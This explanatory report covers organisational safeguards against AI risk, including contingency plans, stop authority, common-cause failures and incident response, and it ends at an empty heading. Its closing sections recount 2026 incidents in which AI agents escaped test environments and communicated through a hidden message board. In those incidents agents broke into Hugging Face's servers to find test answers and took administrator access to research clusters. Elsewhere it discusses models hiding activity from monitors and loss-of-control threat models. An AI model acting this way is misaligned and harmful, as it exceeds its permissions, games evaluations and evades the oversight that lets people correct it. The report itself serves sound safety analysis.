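# Organisational safeguards against AI risk: contingency plans, decision authority, safety culture and regulation

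## What organisational safeguards are and why technical ones depend on them

Organisational safeguards against AI risk are plans, roles, norms and rules that reduce risk by changing how people in an organisation act. These organisations are mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much AI safety research is about how to train models to behave well, test them and confine them with software. Organisational safeguards apply to the people who decide when to test a model, whether to believe the results and what to do next. Older hazardous industries, such as nuclear power and shipping, have decades of experience with such safeguards and their failures. AI companies have a short record, though it grew quickly in 2026, when several models acted outside their limits and developers paused training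 runs.

An engineer can build and test a switch that cuts a model off from its computers within seconds. The switch is a technical safeguard, a property of the model or of the software and hardware around it. Someone must also decide who may use the switch, on what evidence, and whether that person needs a manager's consent first. These rules are an organisational safeguard. Without them, the switch may go unused for hours while staff look for someone senior enough to approve its use. Organisational safeguards also depend on technical ones, since the authority to stop a model has no effect without a working switch.

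Safety researchers make much the same distinction. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, separates technical defences such as backup systems, and human ones such as training, from "organizational, institutional, and regulatory defenses", which include procedures, certification and work rules. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a standard example of how one kind of defence can undo another. The plan for a test that night required operators to switch off the reactor's emergency core cooling system, and as the reactor grew unstable they disabled its remaining defences too. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, notes that in many accidents, as at Chernobyl, operators disable a defence in pursuit of a goal that seems sensible at the time.

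### Four kinds of safeguard

A contingency plan sets out in advance which event triggers which action, who takes it and when normal work may resume. Planning ahead gives people time to think through difficult decisions before an emergency. For an AI company, the event might be a model reaching the open internet from a closed test, and the action might be to end the test and revoke the model's passwords.

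Decision authority determines who may start, halt or release a model. Those with the right to decide (formal authority) may lack effective control over the decision (real authority), which often lies with whoever has the information. For example, a board may have the right to block a release but know only what the product team tells it. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a training run, deployment or release without first getting permission. Many companies refer such decisions to more senior staff. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, describes a centralised review that includes senior decision-makers.

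Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation's members give to safety when it conflicts with other goals. If an engineer sees a strange test result two days before a launch, whether she reports it and whether anyone thanks her depend more on culture than on written rules. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists safety culture as one layer of defence for AI, alongside measures such as information security and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

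Internal regulation means binding rules that a company sets for itself, with staff who check that colleagues follow them. External regulation comes from the state. For example, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Mission critical*, 2023). California's Senate Bill 53 combines the two by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, so the state enforces rules that the companies have largely drafted.

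### Where the risky decisions fall

A developer makes risky decisions during training, internal deployment and public release. During training, the developer decides how capable to make the model, which tools and network connections to give it, and whether to continue after a worrying test result. A model can already do damage at this stage if its training lets it run programs or reach other computers.

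Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model is released publicly. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

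Public release adds many users, some of them malicious, and a developer cannot take back a model it has published for download. But release also lets outsiders examine the model and complain about it. Before release, almost everyone who could notice a problem works for the developer or under contract to it, so the earlier stages depend more on organisational safeguards.

Developers have tried to tie these decisions to evidence through frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer has said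 it will add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quotes, has two such levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For a High model, OpenAI commits to security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

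METR counted nine of the twelve frameworks with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Such counts go out of date quickly because developers keep revising the documents. For example, METR used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

A threshold is partly technical and partly organisational. Tests produce a score, but a person has to judge whether the score means the model has crossed the threshold, and another may have to tell the sales team that the launch won't go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion over key decisions like these and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of them.

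### Reason's layers and latent conditions

Reason developed the best-known account of how organisational weaknesses turn into accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts that he worked on it for about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which made the account famous, describes a hazardous system as a stack of defensive layers. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some rely on people, and others depend on procedures and administrative controls. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through.

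Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that goes off so often that nobody trusts it, can lie dormant for years. They come from the decisions of designers, procedure writers and managers, which were not necessarily bad at the time. Reason argues that nobody can foresee the exact form of the next slip, but an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before an accident.

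Reason's 1990 paper traces how senior executives' decisions lead to unsafe acts. Executives divide money, people and time between production and safety. Line managers turn that division into schedules, training and maintenance. These produce working conditions, such as fatigue or haste, that make unsafe acts more likely. In support, Reason cites an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants, received in 1983 and 1984, in which investigators identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Most causes lay in maintenance or in decisions by management.

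The percentages come from one industry four decades ago and depend on how investigators sorted causes. Reason himself called the idea that accidents happen when something triggers hidden faults "far from being a workable theory", and warned that it would be of little use if investigators could recognise the faults only after an accident. AI companies face the same problem, because almost any organisation has some understaffing and some clumsy procedures, and Reason's idea alone gives no way to tell which of them will contribute to an accident.

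### What a shared cause does to the layers

A common reading of the picture, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* sets out, has the holes opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. If that were the whole story, a developer could buy almost any degree of safety by adding layers. Suppose that a developer has three layers, that each fails 1 time in 10, and that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance that all three fail together is

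0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now add a single cause that disables all three layers at once, 1 time in 100. In the other 99 cases the layers fail independently, as before. The chance of total failure becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.01099, or about 1.1 in 100.

The shared cause makes the system eleven times as likely to fail and accounts for nearly all of the risk. Adding a fourth layer, as good as the others and open to the same cause, would reduce the risk only to about 1.01 in 100, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.6 in 100. Extra layers also have a drawback, since Reason observes that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it.

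In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten AI safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together only once in ten billion trials. If the techniques always failed under the same conditions, using all ten would be no safer than using one.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to the root cause. Their list of coupling factors includes the same hardware, location, staff and procedures. They also describe a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 for estimating the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. Its weights, which are expert judgements, are highest for procedures,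 ahead of physical separation. In the worked example above, the common cause share is about 9%. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, yields between 1% and 10% for sensors, so the example is towards the high end of what engineers assume for hardware. Nobody has a comparable figure for the layers inside an AI company.

Nuclear operators have the best data on the subject. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 events in which a shared cause impaired two or more components. In 173 of them, every redundant component failed at once. Human action in design or operation was the main cause of these complete failures, ahead of manufacturing defects. The project also studied 142 events that showed signs of poor safety culture. Weak work planning was the most common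 deficit, followed by weak individual responsibility. One error can reach every redundant pump because the same people often service them all by the same procedure. Analysts picked these 142 events because they looked like cultural failures, and often had to infer the deficits from written descriptions, so the study is weak evidence of how many failures a better culture would have prevented.

In an AI company the layers might be a test for dangerous abilities, a monitor that flags suspicious actions by the model, and a panel that must approve each release. Deadline pressure can weaken all of these nominally separate layers in the same week. Testers cut the test short, the engineers who should read the monitor's alerts are busy with the launch, and the panel gets little documentation and only an afternoon to read it. Such pressure tends to prevail, Reason explains, because money spent on production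 brings fairly certain results and quick, pleasant feedback, while money spent on safety brings neither. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, its crew was overworked, undermanned and under strong pressure from management to keep to a tight schedule.

Unclear ownership can leave working safeguards unused without anyone noticing. Suppose a research team gives a model new tools for internal use, and the research and security teams each assume the other is monitoring it. Nobody repeats the test with the new tools or extends the monitor to cover them, and the panel never meets because nobody was responsible for submitting the change.

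Ignoring warnings causes damage over a longer period. A near miss or an engineer's concern is often the only sign that a layer has a hole in it. Reason describes how managers filter out bad news by blaming a poor safety record on careless operators and reassuring themselves with a list of the safety devices already in place. Where managers do this habitually, holes in every layer stay open longer and are more likely to coincide.

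### The limit: missing technical knowledge

A well-run organisation can make sure that people use the safeguards they have, but it cannot supply safeguards that nobody knows how to build. A rule that operators must keep the cooling system on protects a reactor because engineers understand how to cool one. Developers have no comparable understanding of how to make an AI model safe, so requiring them to do so before release does not give the same protection. Dung and Mai hold that no single technique guarantees sufficient safety, and cite an experiment in which several standard training methods, even when combined, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defence for AI but judges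 it unlikely to be enough by itself.

Where the knowledge is missing, an organisation can only wait, restrict use or stop. These options can prevent harm, but a company needs clear authority and tolerance of bad news to choose them in time. They are also expensive, and Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the conditions that could make many technical methods fail at once.

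## How a contingency plan for an AI emergency is built

A developer that discovers that a released model is more dangerous than it thought may have to restrict or withdraw it within hours, before anyone has all the facts. A complete contingency plan for such a case has seven parts: a scenario, an observable trigger, a severity level, a named owner, an action authorised in advance, a list of people to notify and a condition for resuming normal work. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for AI companies, adapted American government guidance on computer security incidents.

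### The seven parts

The scenario describes how harm could come about, in enough detail for staff to work out what they would see and could do. For example, "a novice uses the model to produce a known pathogen" is specific enough for staff to know which tests to run and what to look for in the logs, while "terrorists misuse the model" is too vague to prepare for. Without a scenario, a company may build tools for the wrong emergency. No list of scenarios will be complete, so O'Brien and colleagues also recommend training staff for behaviour nobody has yet identified, with general rules for judging severity and temporary restrictions to use during an investigation.

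A trigger is the event that starts the plan. Staff must be able to observe it, so a test score can be a trigger but "the model becomes dangerous" can't. In the exercises described by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose countries faced a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They had no agreed triggers for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Triggers can also be so sensitive that staff stop trusting them. For a few events, though, waiting for proof of harm is worse than a false alarm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of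 control by the developer as grounds for immediate escalation.

Severity levels help a company match its response to the danger. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Without such a scale, a company tends to send the chief executive either every alarm or none.

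A contingency plan needs an owner, who makes the decision, and a deputy for when the owner is unreachable. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to gain computing power. By 5 a.m. the security team works out that someone or something has hacked the service, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down because the company's plan lets her do so without further permission; if the plan had no owner, the model would keep running until someone senior woke up.

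Authorising an action in advance spares the owner from negotiating with colleagues who will bear the commercial cost. Some actions must be automatic because people are too slow. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A filter must also block instructions for making a pathogen before they reach the user, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But automatic rules cover only the dangers their designers foresaw, so O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to act manually even when no preset threshold has been crossed.

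The plan lists whom to notify, including the company's lawyers and press office, customers, government agencies and the firms that host the model. Customers whose services protect lives should hear first because they need time to switch to something else. Other developers may need a warning too, since their models may have the same weakness. Without the list, staff would have to look up phone numbers during the emergency, and a hospital might learn of the problem only when its software stops working. Laws in some places also set deadlines for reporting to the authorities.

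Finally, the condition for resuming states what evidence would justify restoring the model and who must review it. Without this condition, the decision falls to whoever is under most pressure to restore service. O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high standard for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. They also call for a plan in case no fix works, which may mean retiring the model permanently.

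### From restricting a model to withdrawing it

O'Brien, Ee and Williams use "deployment correction" for any restriction that a developer places on a model after release. They describe five kinds:

- restrictions on users, such as banning some accounts or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering answers, limiting how far the model can act on its own, or ending customers' ability to retrain it;
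- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it.

A developer can combine these measures to suit the danger. A filter suits a model that reveals pathogen designs, while a cap on prompts slows a large automated campaign. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises its hourly cap and then discovers that political groups are using fleets of AI agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

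These measures work only if the developer controls access to the model, so they don't work on published weights or stolen copies. Even when a model runs only on the developer's servers, a restriction may come too late. For example, closing a user's account doesn't stop others from using a pathogen design that the user has already shared.

Companies had used some of these measures before 2023. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Since then, developers have mostly added advance commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect eleven days before *Deployment corrections* appeared, had a rule for a released model that turned out to be more capable than tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers,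 check existing uses for a safety emergency and, if it found one, quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to continue service. It expected that it would not usually need to withdraw the model, because its thresholds included a safety margin. In a later version, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Most of the frameworks in METR's count also include conditions for halting deployment.

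### Why withdrawal is costly, and what lowers the cost

Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone depended on them. Withdrawing a model that has been on sale for a year breaks the other companies' products that use it, and in fields such as health care or energy the interruption could lead to deaths. The developer loses revenue, may owe refunds and may lose customers to a competitor. If the competitor is less careful, the withdrawal may not reduce the overall risk. Service contracts that guarantee the model will be available for a minimum share of the time can also put pressure on the developer to restore it early.

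A fallback is a substitute that customers can switch to, such as the developer's previous model, ordinary software or human operators. It needs testing in advance, because the previous model may have the same dangerous ability and some products will fail on a model that can't process as much text at once. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contract terms that let the developer restrict a model, make exceptions to availability guarantees in an emergency, settle compensation beforehand and require customers in critical sectors to maintain a backup. They concede that some customers will neglect their backups despite the contract. They also suggest that developers could pool the losses from withdrawals, as shipowners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs.

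A simple calculation shows why these preparations matter. Suppose that a developer receives a warning about a model and needs three days to confirm it. If the warning is correct, leaving the model available for those days will cause an expected $100 million of harm. Withdrawing it for three days prevents the harm but costs $50 million. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the chance that the warning is correct exceeds

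50 ÷ 100 = 50%.

If a fallback and better contracts reduce the cost of withdrawal to $10 million, the probability of harm needed to justify it drops to 10%. For a temporary filter that costs $2 million and works equally well, it is 2%. Cheaper responses let a developer act on weaker evidence, which is usually all it has in the first hours. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown.

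However, the calculation includes harm to everyone. A company that pays the full cost of withdrawal but bears only a small part of the harm will wait for stronger evidence than it should. Fallbacks reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

### A worked example: a biological threshold crossed after release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. Tier 2, like the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Suppose a developer uses the same tiers and releases a model that its tests placed in Tier 1. Two weeks later, outside testers find a way of prompting the model that puts it in Tier 2. Developers should expect such surprises, because better prompting and tools can bring out abilities that a one-time test missed.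 OpenAI treats the result of such a test as a lower bound for this reason.

The developer's plan for this case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A released model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and tests before release missed it. |
| Trigger | One credible test result, internal or external, that puts the model in Tier 2; or logs that show a user receiving such help. |
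| Severity | Amber on the first credible test result. Red if a second team confirms it and the filters do not hold, or if any user has received such help. |
| Owner | The safety duty manager. A named deputy takes over after 15 minutes without a reply. |
| Action authorised in advance | Amber: within an hour, block answers on high-risk biology, suspend retraining by customers and admit no new users. Red: move all users to the previous model, which has passed the same tests. |
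| People to notify | Within an hour: chief executive, security, legal. Same day: safety-critical customers, then all others; the government's biosecurity contact; other developers. |
| Condition for resuming | An internal and an external team both fail to obtain the dangerous help from the repaired model. An executive outside the product team approves a gradual return. |

O'Brien and colleagues give a similar example, in which the company first calls an emergency meeting and then decides whether to switch most users to an older model. The plan above puts a narrow restriction in place before the meeting because the restriction does little harm and is easy to reverse. If the testers were wrong, it will have frustrated some biologists and students for a few days.

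Deciding whether to move from amber to red is harder. A filter that stops the testers' prompts may not stop others, and the second team may need days to reach a view while sales staff argue that the filter is working. Someone still has to make the judgement, and the plan specifies who. The developer also has to search two weeks of logs for anyone who has already received dangerous help. Neither the filter nor the withdrawal affects what those users know, so the government's biosecurity contact is on the list.

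Unlike O'Brien and colleagues' version, the plan has no exception that lets safety-critical customers keep their access. An exception would spare a hospital some disruption but give attackers a reason to break into the hospital's account. An exception makes more sense where the previous model can't do the hospital's work.

### What developers disclose about their plans

OpenAI has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and summarises it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams investigate its cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. Afterwards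 OpenAI works on longer-term fixes, checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities and may review what it has learned.

Of the seven parts, the summary covers scenarios fairly well, through its risk categories and tiers, and describes detection and notification in general terms. OpenAI does not disclose its severity levels, who is in charge of an incident, what that person may do without approval or what evidence would allow a restricted model to return, and it does not mention exercises. It lists by job title the people who may propose changes to the framework, including the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer, so it could have identified the person in charge of an incident in the same way.

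OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk might no longer hold. These conditions would make good triggers. But if those reasons no longer hold for a model covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's stated response is a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report. It doesn't specify any restriction on the model in the meantime.

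The internal plan may well fill these gaps. OpenAI has a reason to keep parts of it secret, because an attacker who knew the exact triggers could stay just below them. That reason does not apply to the owner's job title or how often staff practise the plan. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the plan is complete.

Anthropic has published less about responding to incidents. In a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite, the company committed to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has chapters on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none on incident response. At RAND, an American research organisation,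 Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked at frameworks across the industry in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* and found that developers had not settled on a consistent approach to escalating risks.

### Government plans for loss of control

A company can withdraw a model only while it controls the computers on which the model runs. If a model copied itself to machines elsewhere, stopping it would require help from cloud providers, network operators and probably several governments. Somani and colleagues call this loss of control, meaning that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to such an incident, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers define the problem together,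 that governments consider compulsory reporting, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

California, New York and the EU now require developers to report AI incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*. An official who receives such a report may therefore have no procedure to follow. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China has more to build on, because a single framework called "One Plan, Three Systems" has organised its emergency management since the early 2000s. However, that framework developed around familiar kinds of disaster, and the paper describes catastrophic AI risks as unprecedented.

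Researchers have begun to outline what a government plan would contain. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose nature and timing they can't predict. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is outside human control. His framework separates response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage). Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments draft international agreements now so that they don't have to negotiate them from scratch during a crisis.

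### Are such plans fantasy documents?

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that plans of this kind prepare anyone for an emergency. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined official plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents" because he thought they had no real chance of success but reassured the public and the organisation that someone was in control. Guillén (2001) describes some of them in a review of the book. The US Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. Plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident relied on emergency workers staying at their posts instead of looking after their families.

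Clarke argues that planners treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies often deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their storm plans. AI developers are open to the same criticism because they borrow from cybersecurity. A procedure designed for a human intruder may not work on a model that can recognise a test and hide what it is doing. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain such a model.

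Guillén finds that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they make disasters more likely by lulling people into neglecting prevention. Guillén suspects that the second view is right but thinks the book needed better support for it. Clarke also accepts that realistic planning reduced the harm in several disasters, so his objection applies to some plans more than others. A developer can move customers from one hosted model to another, and companies have withdrawn models before. But a plan to recover every copy of a model that is spreading by itself would be much more like the Postal Service's plan.

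The usual reply to Clarke is that exercises can show that a plan is a fantasy before a disaster does. Other fields already require them. British law, for instance, requires emergency responders to hold regular exercises, according to *The myth of preparedness*, an essay critical of the practice. Exercises are less established in AI. In December 2025, 36 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed AI incidents at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises the discussion, reports that many organisations have response plans but often have not tested them, and that staff may have had no training or have forgotten it. Participants supported these points in discussion, but nobody surveyed the organisations concerned.

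Evidence from exercises comes mainly from RAND and concerns governments. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times with different players acting as the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. They wanted to shut down the infected systems but judged that the government was poorly equipped to do so and had no detailed plan for it.

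They also discovered that their preferred responses conflicted. An attack by China seemed to call for military preparations, while a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they could not do both. So they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Such steps are good candidates to authorise in advance, and a planner working alone might not have seen the need for them. Shamir and colleagues report that in the European exercises, officials had no independent way to test the model at the centre of the crisis, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risk.

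These results only partly support the reply to Clarke. About two thirds of the 50 players in the American exercises were analysts rather than current or former officials. The designers decided in advance that the AI would escape, so the game is not evidence of how likely an escape is. More importantly, the players found that a plan was missing, which is easier than finding a flaw in a plan that exists. Neither set of exercises tested a developer's own plan or measured whether the participants handled a later emergency better.

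A discussion around a table can't show whether a shutdown command works or whether the fallback model can handle the extra traffic. To test these, a developer would have to hold a drill in which staff actually move some customers to the older model, preferably at night and without warning. Even then, the lessons may go no further than a report. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the reports organisations write after disasters are often fantasy documents, produced to prove that someone has done something. A developer can guard against this by repeating the drill and checking whether the earlier faults have been fixed.

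## How incident response worked in the 2026 failures

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's models left the environments meant to confine them. OpenAI published times for many of the events, so outsiders can work out where its response was slow. They could not do this from the summary of its response plan.

### Four parts of response time

The time between a model's first forbidden action and the moment it stops has four parts. Detection lasts until a monitor or a person raises an alert. Acknowledgement lasts until someone on duty starts looking at the alert. Decision lasts until a person or an automatic rule orders a stop, and execution lasts until the order takes effect. Total exposure is the sum:

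exposure = detection + acknowledgement + decision + execution.

Adding up the delays shows which one is worth reducing. A faster monitor hardly helps a company whose staff take hours to decide, and a faster switch is useless if nobody has noticed the problem. The total measures exposure rather than harm, since a model can do a lot of damage in a minute or none in a day.

### The incident of 20 September

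On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later. A human reviewer acknowledged it after roughly 3 more minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. On these figures, exposure was

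12 minutes (detection) + 3 (acknowledgement) + 147 (decision and execution) = 162 minutes.

More than 90% of the exposure came after a person knew about the problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives similar times, with the alert arriving within 15 minutes.

The two accounts differ on the cause of the delay. Tom's Hardware reports that an automatic "kill switch" failed and that engineers eventually stopped the run by hand, which suggests slow execution. According to CIOL, OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the job automatically, which suggests a slow decision. Both may be true, since the switch could have failed while staff waited for it to work. Repairing the switch would not resolve the confusion, which calls for a clear rule about who should act.

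In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, OpenAI said it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority and staff had followed the rule, the run would have stopped about 42 minutes after the model's request, two hours earlier than it did.

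### The 11-day pause

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. A spokesperson said training would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access during training.

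The results suggest that the pause was worthwhile, but they also cast doubt on an earlier two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, announced in August. OpenAI used that pause to strengthen and attack the same kind of research environment, but the work either missed some ways out of it or did not prevent new ones from appearing.

OpenAI made its own confidence the condition for resuming, but a contingency plan should set a more specific condition. The company later reported something more concrete, that its testers had found no easy way for agents to get onto the internet while hiding their activity from its monitoring. A determined agent might still find a harder route. OpenAI ran the tests, decided that they were good enough and published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after restarting.

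METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported on 22 October that an outside pilot review earlier in the year had also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

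### The July breach of Hugging Face

The July incident lasted much longer because OpenAI did not know it was happening. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without several safeguards that it applies to the models it sells. Agents left their test environments. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

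Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | Agents go on using the board in June. |
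| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity. Responders trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test and find the message board. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | A shared service has crashed under the agents' activity. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs the known weaknesses and resumes testing on 7 July. |
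| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later. |

At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by the end of June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating. They treated the outage as a security fault. Their repairs incidentally erased the messages, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. Security staff could fix each security hole, but apparently nobody was responsible for finding out why the agents kept looking for them. OpenAI now says some of these early signs should have led to a faster response.

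According to the published timeline, agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The alert that eventually led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Detection therefore took about 276 hours and the remaining stages about 5.6 hours. Detection made up 98% of the exposure time, compared with 7% in September.

Agents triggered even this late alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's, six days after the breach. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, when the two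 companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

The later stages of the response were slow as well. In the five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the breach had stopped, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, including an Australian government agency that waited 84 days for notice.

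### Why detection failed

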